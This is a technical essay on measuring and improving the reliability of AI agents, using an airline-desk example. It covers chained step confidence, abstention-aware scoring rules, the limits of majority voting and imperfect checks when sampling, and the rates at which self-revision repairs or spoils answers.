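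Multiplying calibrated step confidences doesn't reliably produce a calibrated confidence for the run. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step task and one toss of a fair coin. Suppose both steps succeed on heads and both fail on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so 50% is a calibrated confidence for each. The product is 25%, but the run succeeds 50% of the time. If the first step instead succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the step confidences and their product stay the same, but the run never succeeds.

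For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two steps that are each 95% likely to succeed will both succeed in 90.3% of runs if they are independent, 92.6% if the correlation between their outcomes (ρ) is 0.5, and 95% if they always succeed or fail together. With 95% confidence in each of ten steps, the chance that the whole run succeeds can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 50% if no two failures ever occur in the same run, because each step then spoils a different 5% of runs, and 95% if all the failures occur in the same runs.

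Positive correlation is the more likely case at an airline desk, because an agent that misreads the fare class at the start will probably get later steps wrong too. The simple product of the step success rates is then too low. Lin and colleagues found this pattern in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, where the product understated the real success rate for all but the shortest sequences. On chains of questions, they found a small positive correlation in only one of four conditions. They also point out that positive correlation can't explain a product that is much too high, which suggests that the step confidences are inaccurate.

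An exact calculation multiplies together each step's chance of succeeding given that every earlier step succeeded. If the first step is 95% likely to be right, and each of the nine later steps is 99% likely to be right when all the steps before it were, the whole run succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.99⁹, or about 87%. These conditional chances are harder to estimate for later steps because fewer test runs reach them without an error.

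All of these calculations multiply the steps' success rates, which assumes that one failed step ruins the run. But agents often notice a mistake and fix it, for instance by repeating a search that returned the wrong date. If steps are independent and 95% reliable, and the agent repairs 80% of its failures before they matter, each step becomes 99% reliable and ten of them succeed about 90% of the time instead of 60%. A correct step can also leave no way forward, as when the agent correctly cancels the old ticket and then finds the new flight full. One could count a step as successful only if the run can still succeed afterwards. Multiplying would then be valid, but nobody at the desk can observe whether a step meets that definition.

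It is therefore safer to estimate the whole run's chance of success directly and compare the estimates with how runs actually end. Oh and colleagues require average uncertainty over the full trajectory to be lower for successful runs than for failed ones. This tests only discrimination between the two groups, so an agent whose uncertainty estimates were all far too high could meet it.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

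Most benchmarks give an agent 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores 0. Guessing therefore scores better on average, however small p is, and developers who select models by such scores will end up with models that guess.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and revised it for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. One of the nine was SWE-bench, the source of many of the programming results above. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters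 wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 and abstention 0. The expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

and multiplying by 1 − t gives p − t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if p is greater than t.

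For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the expected score is p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty as 2; the *Nature* version has 3.) On average, an answer scores 0.2 points at 80% confidence, 0 at 75%, and −0.6 at 60%. Giving 0.75 points for abstention, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one creates the same incentive and may be easier for some readers to follow.

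The ten bookings show how the penalty changes which behaviour scores best:

| What the agent delivers | Right-or-wrong score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten results | 6 | −6 |
| Only the five at 90% confidence | 4 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The penalty also reveals the faults of the other two agents. The agent that always states 60% would never reach the threshold and would score 0. The agent that states 98% or 99% would deliver everything and score −6, despite its perfect discrimination.

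Kalai and colleagues tested whether the choice of score affects which methods look worth adopting. They had four leading models of late 2025 answer each question twice and abstain if they judged their two answers inconsistent. With no scoring rule in the prompt, this method reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the same answers were scored with a penalty of 1 per error, the method raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including zero, where the models picked the better of their two answers instead of abstaining.

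A penalty gives a model a reason to abstain but doesn't tell it how likely it is to be right, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes about an equivalent rule. Without the extra method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. They did abstain more as the threshold rose. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found no such response in much smaller open models. Telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75, but with that instruction, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A high abstention rate can therefore result from the wording of the prompt. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a larger model responded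 to both its confidence and the threshold, but not in the right proportion. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was about 67%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer, although the rule called for an answer.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited because real users rarely state a confidence threshold. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) therefore doesn't disclose the scoring rule to the products it tests, which answer questions from a collection of documents. The penalty for a wrong answer is 4, so answering is worthwhile only at 80% confidence or more. This measures how the products behave for ordinary customers, but a product may score low only because its maker assumed a different threshold.

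### Setting the threshold from costs

The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up acronym with a false claim about how much weight an elevator can carry. An airline can calculate its threshold for refunds. Suppose a wrong refund costs $400 and handing the request to an employee costs $20. If p is the probability that the agent is right, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $400, which is less than $20 only if p is above 95%. In the scoring rule, a 95% threshold corresponds to a penalty of 0.95/0.05 = 19. C. K. Chow published the general form of this threshold rule in 1970.

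The calculation assumes that the employee is always right. If employees get 2% of these requests wrong, a handover costs $20 + 0.02 × $400 = $28, and the threshold falls to 93%. The calculation also assumes that errors cost the same whenever they happen. Lin and colleagues point out that two runs with the same chance of failure can need different treatment, because sending an email to the wrong person is harder to undo than opening the wrong file. They recommend comparing the expected outcomes of stepping in and of letting the agent continue. An airline might let an agent search for flights at 60% confidence but require 95% before the agent issues a refund.

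Right, wrong and abstain are also crude categories for an agent's work. An itinerary may have the correct flights and one wrong meal request, and an agent that is unsure about a date can ask the customer instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues accept that their three categories leave out such cases.

### Confidence and being right

Critics can object that knowing how likely a result is to be right doesn't make it right. A passenger who lands in the wrong city gains little from learning that the agent had given her booking a well-calibrated 70% chance of being right. An agent that is right one time in ten is perfectly calibrated if it states 10% every time, but nobody would call its work correct. An agent that was always right could simply state 100% every time. On this objection, calibration is a property of the agent's reports about its work, and effort spent on it would be better spent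 on making fewer mistakes.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper for general readers, replies that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no answer that anyone could find. A model can still avoid errors on them by abstaining. This reply works well for the customer who asks what her insurer will decide, but it is weaker for tasks such as isLeapYear, which always have a right answer that a better program would give.

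Supporters can also say they want confidence as well as success. The scoring rules reflect this, since only right answers earn points and an agent that always abstains gets 0. This seems the most defensible form of the view, but it doesn't settle how much accuracy a company should give up for better warnings.

One way to decide is to compare the airline's costs. Over 1,000 requests, an agent that is right 99% of the time but gives no warnings makes 10 unnoticed errors, which cost $4,000. An agent that is right 90% of the time and flags exactly its 100 failures costs $2,000 in handovers, so in this case Rabanser and colleagues are right to prefer predictable failures. But if the second agent flags 150 requests and catches 90 of its 100 errors, the same proportions as in the insurance example, the handovers cost $3,000 and the ten missed errors cost $4,000, for a total of $7,000. With 150 handovers,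 it would have to catch at least 98 of its 100 errors to cost less than the agent that gives no warnings.

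## Whether taking more samples makes the chosen answer more often right

An airline that can't rely on a single run could have the agent work out each request several times on a copy of the database, then act on the best result. Choosing the best result is easy if there is a reliable check, but most requests have none. The workflow then has to choose between conflicting results without a reliable way to tell which are right.

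Coverage (pass@k), the chance that at least one sample is right, can only rise as the agent takes more samples. The chance that the delivered sample is right can rise, level off or fall, because it also depends on how that sample is selected.

### Ten thousand answers to each problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, showed that a workflow can generate a right answer far more often than it chooses one. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answer each of 128 competition mathematics problems 10,000 times. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples, was 82.9% with 100 samples and 98.44% with 10,000. They then chose one answer per problem without the answer key, by taking the most common answer, taking the answer that a second model scored highest, or holding a vote weighted by those scores. Between 100 and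 10,000 samples, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems answered correctly.

Programming tasks gave a better result because tests could identify the successful attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports, an open model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. The 56% may be too high, because for 11.3% of the tasks, the tests gave inconsistent results when Brown and colleagues ran them repeatedly on the same patch. With 250 attempts, a faulty patch is more likely to pass such tests by chance. The benchmark also supplied the tests, whereas somebody would have to write them for a new bug.

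High coverage can also be weak evidence of ability. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, answered 0.27% of the mathematics problems correctly with one sample, but with 10,000 samples it got at least one right answer on 57% of them. Many of those right answers were presumably guesses, since answers to such problems are often small whole numbers. But when the researchers read the reasoning behind 105 right answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to easier school problems, they found it valid in more than 90% of cases. A better selection method would therefore have had soundly reasoned answers to choose from.

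### Why a vote can settle on the wrong answer

The simplest way to choose an answer is a majority vote, which researchers also call self-consistency. The workflow draws several samples and returns the most common answer. This works if the correct samples agree with each other and the errors are spread over many different answers.

Suppose that the right answer to a question has a probability of 40%, one particular wrong answer has 45%, and the remaining 15% is spread over many rare answers. If the software breaks ties at random, the vote does as follows:

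| Samples | Right answer among them | Right answer delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 43% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 29% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 4% |

Ten votes help slightly because rare answers then almost never win. Beyond ten, extra votes mostly make the more common of the two leading answers more likely to win, and here that answer is wrong. Its expected lead grows in proportion to the number of samples, n, while the random variation in the lead grows only with √n.

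Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the resulting limit the modal ceiling. By the law of large numbers, the share of samples that give each answer approaches that answer's probability, so the vote approaches the model's most common answer, or mode. Over a whole benchmark, the accuracy of voting therefore approaches

the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right,

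whatever the budget. The table shows three of their measurements. GSM8K consists of school word problems and MATH-500 of harder competition problems.

| Questions and model | One sample | Vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 10,000 samples | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, 10,000 samples | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 256 samples | 27% | 45% | 88% |

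Voting clearly beat a single sample in all three cases. On MATH-500, it had made nearly all of its gains by about 64 samples. The right answer can win without getting more than half the votes. The model answered only 20% of the MATH-500 problems correctly more than half the time, so in more than half of the 45% that voting got right, the right answer was only the most common one. These are small, old models. A stronger model also has a ceiling, but a higher one, because its most common answer is right more often.

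Voting over more samples can raise average accuracy even when it makes a right answer less likely on most questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. A vote over 64 samples lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for the first model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the second. If a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, a vote may cut that chance to zero, which counts as harm but is a loss of only 10 points, while a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points. Someone who has to choose one policy for all questions should care more about the average, which voting improved a little.

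Bay and Yearick also describe a correlation ceiling, which limits something different: how precisely repeated samples can measure a benchmark score. Let s be the average success rate and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of two samples for the same task. The variance of the share of successes in n samples is

s(1 − s) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n,

so n samples are worth only n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones, and never more than 1/ρ. In the earlier example of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, where success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, ρ is 1/3. Twenty runs of a task are then worth 2.7 independent results, and a million are worth three. On the mathematics problems, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61, so even 10,000 answers to each problem were worth only about two.

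This correlation arises because some problems are harder than others, not because the samples for one problem influence one another. When Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions on the same problems, the correlation left after allowing for difficulty was about 0.0007. A vote on a single question stops improving with more samples because the model's most common answer is wrong, and this would happen even if every sample were completely independent.

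### Delivering the first sample that passes a check

A check can find a right answer that is rare, which a vote can't do. But most checks accept some wrong answers, so taking more samples also creates more chances to accept a wrong one.

Suppose that 10% of an agent's samples are right. The check accepts 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones, and the workflow delivers the first sample that the check accepts. For each sample, the probabilities are:

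- right and accepted: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09;
- wrong and accepted: 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045;
- rejected: 1 − 0.09 − 0.045 = 0.865.

To deliver a right result on attempt i, the workflow must reject i − 1 samples and then accept a right one, which has probability 0.865^(i−1) × 0.09. Adding these up for a budget of N samples gives

chance of delivering a right result = (0.09/0.135) × (1 − 0.865^N).

| Budget | Coverage | Delivers a right result | Delivers a wrong result | Delivers nothing |
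|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.0% | 4.5% | 86.5% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 34.4% | 17.2% | 48.4% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 51.0% | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 66.6% | 33.3% | 0.1% |
| No limit | 100% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |

In every row, the workflow delivers two right answers for every wrong one. A bigger budget makes the workflow more likely to deliver an answer, but that answer is no more likely to be right.

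In general, if samples are right with probability p and the check accepts right ones at rate τ and wrong ones at rate f, the ceiling is

τp/[τp + f(1 − p)].

No matter how many samples are taken, this check falls far short of the 95% that the airline needed before issuing a refund. To reach 95%, its false acceptance rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5%. Rejecting right results also does more damage here than in a loop with a sound check, where it mostly adds attempts. If the check accepted only 45% of right results instead of 90%, the ceiling would drop from 67% to 50%.

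In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives the same formula for a workflow that chooses at random among all the accepted samples. The two procedures are equally accurate because a sample's place in the order is unrelated to whether it is right. Long searches look worse when Iyengar allows p, τ and f to differ between tasks, as they do in practice.

Suppose that half of an airline's requests are easy (p = 0.5) and half are hard (p = 0.01), with the same check as before. A result that passes on the first attempt is right 86% of the time, compared with 50% on the fifth attempt and 17% on the eleventh. By the eleventh attempt, the workflow has finished nearly all the easy requests, and most of the results it accepts for the hard ones are wrong. If a wrong delivery does as much harm as a right one does good, the workflow should stop after five attempts, even though coverage is still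 rising.

Experiments show the same pattern. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had human experts re-examine mathematics solutions that an automatic checker had accepted as training data. The experts judged 28% of the accepted solutions wrong when the model had needed two attempts to get one accepted, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two AI judges found only 24% and 13% wrong in the last group, so relying on them would have led a team to badly underestimate the error rate. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that the best number of attempts at short programming problems was often below ten once they counted the harm from false acceptances. They also concluded that, when tests are imperfect, no amount of resampling lets a weak model match a single attempt by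 a sufficiently strong one.

### Asking more judges

Repeating a weak check probably won't fix it, because a judge that accepts a plausible wrong answer once is likely to accept it again, and other judges are likely to accept it too. A majority vote over many calls would almost never be wrong if the judge's errors were independent from one call to the next and it was right more often than not about every answer.

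Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight AI judges on answers to MATH-500. On average, a judge accepted 93.1% of the right answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking a majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance rate to 95.5% for right answers and 53.4% for wrong ones. The share of problems for which the workflow delivered a right answer changed by less than half a percentage point.

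Whether more calls help depends on a ratio. Suppose that the majority of k calls accepts right answers at rate T_k and wrong ones at rate F_k. For a given task, using k calls instead of one lowers the ceiling if

F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1,

that is, if the vote multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies true ones. Over all the MATH-500 answers, the two factors were 1.052 and 1.026. On GPQA the judges' errors were more scattered. Nine calls cut false acceptances by a quarter and added 1.2 percentage points of accuracy with 4 samples and 4.8 points with 64. The same judges thus gained from repetition on one benchmark and not on the other, and nobody could have known which without labelled answers.

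A check's error rate also depends on which model it checks. Iyengar compared the basic tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with a more thorough set. The basic tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Stronger models seem to make subtler mistakes. An airline that upgrades its agent may therefore make its old check less reliable, and will need to measure the check's error rate again.

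### Agreement as evidence

Many workflows treat agreement among samples as a sign that an answer is right, and accept the answer without review if, say, 80% of the samples match. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) audited this practice using 265,000 samples from a graduate course in which 53 students each put a set of questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times. The rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. The table shows the results for GPQA questions.

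| Model | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority answer wrong on those questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |

The largest model's samples agreed with each other most often, yet nearly half of its high-agreement answers were wrong. For 28% of the questions, every student who ran GPT-4.1 got high agreement and mostly wrong answers, so these errors did not come from one student's prompt. The answer key is probably wrong for some of these questions. Some of the agreement also came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answers fell from 50% to 29%, although the sample was too small to measure the drop precisely.

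GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and doesn't produce the long chains of reasoning that current models do. Such reasoning makes models more accurate, but it could also make their remaining errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested this with 74,944 samples from eight open models. Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, can run with reasoning on or off, so comparing the two modes holds everything else about the model fixed.

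The measure is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If n of the samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the answer a, it is

the sum over wrong answers a of nₐ(nₐ − 1)/[n(n − 1)].

For example, if three of five wrong samples give the same answer and the other two each give a different one, the result is 6/20, or 0.3. Turning reasoning on raised this figure in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks). For the smaller model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The figure was still higher with reasoning on when Althoubi looked only at questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, so the increase isn't simply due to the reasoning model failing on different questions.

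Shared errors hurt a vote only on questions where right answers are in the minority, and reasoning cut the share of these questions from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy, both for models with reasoning and for models without it. Weighting the votes by confidence didn't beat a plain majority vote by a statistically significant margin in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

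The reason wrong samples agree also affects how much weight their agreement deserves. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used some runs to estimate each model's preference among the wrong answers to a question, then simulated independent samples with that preference. The simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement on wrong answers in five open models. For GPT-4.1 models it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. A model's preference for a particular wrong answer is therefore enough to explain most of the agreement. Fifty matching samples reliably show which answer the model prefers, but they are much weaker evidence that the answer is correct than fifty separate opinions would be.

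### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Different models can make the same mistakes, even though their answers should be more independent than repeated samples from one model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

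In Manrique and colleagues' test of 15 models, majority voting beat 11 of them and scored nearly 10 points above their average of about 0.746. The paper's conclusion that voting does not help because the models fail together is therefore too strong. The vote did use the strong models poorly, because it gave a model that scored 0.577 the same weight as one that scored 0.905. It would have been a reasonable choice for someone who had no idea which model was best, but anyone with a few hundred labelled questions could have found the best model and done better.

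The 98.4% coverage is about what random guessing would produce. Each question has four options, so 15 people guessing at random would include the right answer 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of the time. Coverage means very little when there are so few possible answers, so the gap between 98.4% and 84.3% is not good evidence of knowledge that a better vote could recover.

Ding's audit also found some evidence of shared errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which come from different companies, both got 15 of the same GPQA questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. A calculation that allowed for each model's preference for certain answer letters predicted about five matches. The models may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training data, or some of the answer keys may be wrong.

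### Where extra samples pay off

Extra samples help most when the workflow has information from outside the samples about which one is right. A proof checker is the clearest example, but weaker information can be enough.

In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, write eight patches for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A single patch passed the hidden tests on 67.0% of the tasks, and at least one of the eight passed on 79.0%. Their workflow chose a patch without access to those tests. AI critics first rejected weak patches, then other AI calls compared the survivors in pairs, and the workflow delivered the patch that won the most comparisons. It solved 76.4% of the tasks, closing over three quarters of the gap between 67.0% and 79.0%. Doubling the number of patches to 16 raised the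 share of tasks with at least one passing patch only to 79.2%, so solving most of the remaining tasks requires a different model.

Voting would be awkward here because two correct patches rarely have the same text. Comparing answers in pairs avoids that problem and also worked in mathematics, where accuracy on hard competition problems rose from 48.8% to 71.2%, with coverage of 75.0%.

In a separate experiment with an open model, Sunkaraneni and colleagues changed only what the comparing model could read. When it could also read the project's code, the workflow recovered 40% of the available gain, up from 24%. The patches were the same in both conditions, so this is good evidence that selection depends on the information the comparing model has. *TRACE* (2026) describes a way to get extra information from the other runs when agents answer questions by searching for documents. The method links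 the passages that several runs found and uses them to score each run's answer.

Their theory is more optimistic than their results. Suppose that a comparison picks the better of two candidates with probability ½ + σ. If repeated comparisons were independent, the chance that a majority of r votes picks the worse one would be at most

e^(−2rσ²),

so even a tiny advantage would become near-certainty with enough votes. With σ = 0.09, the value measured when the comparing model could read the code, 185 votes would bring the error below 5%. But the measured σ is an average. On some pairs the judge is nearly always right, and on others it is nearly always wrong, as with the wrong answers that got past six of eight judges. Repetition settles the first kind of pair correctly and the second kind wrongly. In the main experiment, going from one vote per pair to three raised the share of solved tasks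 from 75.5% to 76.2%, and further votes brought little improvement.

Selection can also make results worse. Sunkaraneni and colleagues found cases in which a simple rule of thumb beat the AI judge, and others in which the judge's choices were worse than a single sample. In data that Iyengar analysed, filtering a single patch through an AI judge lowered the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some good patches and the workflow had no others to deliver. With four or more patches, a fairly strict threshold for accepting them worked best.

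Agreement among samples can also save money, even when it is weak evidence of correctness. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers have clearly converged. The rule used 60% fewer samples than a fixed budget of 50 and made the same number of errors. The majority answer usually settles early, whether it is right or wrong.

### A pilot with labelled results

An airline could test whether sampling would help by, for example, running the agent 16 times on each of 200 past requests in a copy of the database and having fare specialists label the outcomes. The airline could then measure how often the most common outcome is right, how often at least one run is right, and how often the check accepts right and wrong results. If the most common outcome is usually right, a vote is enough. If right outcomes are common but seldom win the vote, the airline needs a better check. More samples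 will not help with types of request that never succeed.

Iyengar's results support this approach. A planning program used a labelled pilot, typically with 32 samples per task, to choose which models to use, how many samples to draw and how strictly to check them. On new tasks from the same benchmarks, the best version of the program for each setting fell 0.02 to 0.65 percentage points short of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as "use the strongest model" or "ask more judges", lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The program was worse at forecasting exact success rates, which a simple curve sometimes predicted better, but choosing a plan only requires ranking the options correctly.

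The false acceptance rate is the hardest figure to measure. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.5%, the airline would need about 600 independent wrong results, and the check would have to reject all of them. Repeated runs of the same request are not independent, so most of the labelling budget should go to additional requests.

Taking more samples should also be compared with spending the same money on one run of a better model. The workflow built on GPT-5.4 nano, with eight attempts per task and three votes from judges per pair, solved 76.2% of its tasks for about $1.10 each. In a published result, a single run of Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model, scored 76.4% for $1.05. The two figures come from different set-ups, but they don't suggest that the workflow was better value for money.

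## Whether revising an answer makes it more often right

A workflow can give the agent its earlier attempt and ask for a better one, instead of drawing a fresh sample. People usually work this way, correcting a wrong figure in a long report rather than rewriting the whole report. But an agent that reconsiders a right answer may replace it with a wrong one, so revision can lower accuracy as well as raise it.

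### A loop of drafts and feedback

A refinement loop works like the earlier loop for repairing isLeapYear, except that every failed draft goes back to the agent with feedback. At the airline desk, the agent drafts a flight change on a copy of the database, and the workflow collects feedback on it, such as that the fare doesn't allow changes. The workflow delivers the draft if it satisfies the stopping rule; otherwise, the agent writes a new one from the request, the old draft and the feedback.

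The agent's own model can give feedback by rereading the draft, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. Rereading gives the model no new facts, so it helps only if the model can spot mistakes that it failed to avoid. A tool or a test can add facts, such as the fare class in the database or an input on which a program fails. A person can add information that no tool has, such as a customer's explanation that "Friday" meant Friday evening. Almost all experiments on refinement use feedback from models or tools, so researchers know less about revision after people's comments. In the March 2026 study with maintainers, for instance, the agents had only one attempt.

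### Self-Refine and its critics

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, built a loop in which a single model writes the draft, comments on it and revises it. The comments have to be specific. For a slow program that adds up the numbers from 1 to N one by one, a good comment recommends the formula N(N + 1)/2. The loop stops when the model's feedback signals that the draft is good enough, or after four rounds. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

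| Task | First draft | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Making a program faster | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The figures for conversation and sentiment are shares of votes from judges who compared the two versions directly. They show that judges preferred the revised replies, but not that three quarters of the first replies were bad. In mathematics, the loop produced almost no gain because the model seldom found its errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

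Huang, Chen and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models couldn't judge their own reasoning well enough to improve their answers by revising them. They had GPT-4 answer 200 school mathematics problems, review its answers and try again. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. When they used the answer key to stop the revisions at the first right answer, accuracy rose to 97.5%.

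Some earlier reports of large gains had used the answer key in this way. With a key, the loop can't replace a right answer with a wrong one, so even guessing looks like self-correction. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% in at most two rounds with the key. Replacing each wrong answer with a random untried option would have raised it to about 88%. Without the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 41.8% after revision.

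Huang and colleagues also found that weak first prompts could make refinement look useful. In one Self-Refine task, ChatGPT had to write a sentence containing up to 30 given words, and refinement raised its score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues put fuller instructions into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and refining it lowered the score to 75.1.

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work in which a prompted model successfully corrected its answers on general tasks using its own feedback. Models did succeed when they had reliable outside feedback, when they had been trained at large scale to correct themselves, or when the task was unusually suitable, such as one whose answer divides into separate parts.

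### Repaired and spoiled answers

Two rates determine what a round of revision does to accuracy. Let c be the share of wrong answers that the round repairs and b the share of right answers that it spoils. If a share a of the answers is right beforehand, the share afterwards is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c.

A round of revision leaves accuracy unchanged when a = c/(b + c). If b and c stay constant, accuracy moves towards that value from any starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − b − c. The table shows an agent that starts at 70% accuracy and repairs a fifth of its wrong answers per round (c = 0.2).

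| Rounds of revision | Accuracy if b = 0.1 | Accuracy if b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 75.3% |
| 2 | 68.3% | 79.5% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 66.8% | 92.8% |
| No limit | 66.7% | 95.2% |

With b = 0.1, an agent that started at 50% would rise towards the same 66.7%. The next round raises accuracy only if

c/b > a/(1 − a).

An agent that is right 95% of the time gives 19 right answers for every wrong one. Revision therefore makes it right more often only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than 19 times the share of right answers it spoils. This makes revision riskier when first answers are more accurate.

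Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this model and tested it on eight language models over five rounds. They prompted each revision by repeating the question and showing the language model only its latest answer. They measured the rates in one round, and the curves predicted from those rates closely matched the results of later rounds.

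The assumption of constant rates is less safe when some errors are harder to repair than others. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong, and each round has a 40% chance of repairing each of 15 wrong answers but no chance of repairing the other 15. The first round repairs 20% of the wrong answers, the second 15% of those that remain, and the third about 11%. Even if revision never makes a right answer wrong, accuracy levels off at 85%, whereas the model with c = 0.2 and b = 0 predicts that it will approach 100%.

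### What the rates are in practice

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted the wrong answers that 29 open models repaired and the right answers they spoiled when they revised without outside feedback. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and questions about what correlations imply about causes (Corr2Cause). The table gives four of the results. Its last column is not from the paper and assumes that the rates stay constant.

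| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired (c) | Right answers spoiled (b) | Right after one revision | c/(b + c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 86.1% | 92% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 87.6% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 88.2% | 87% |

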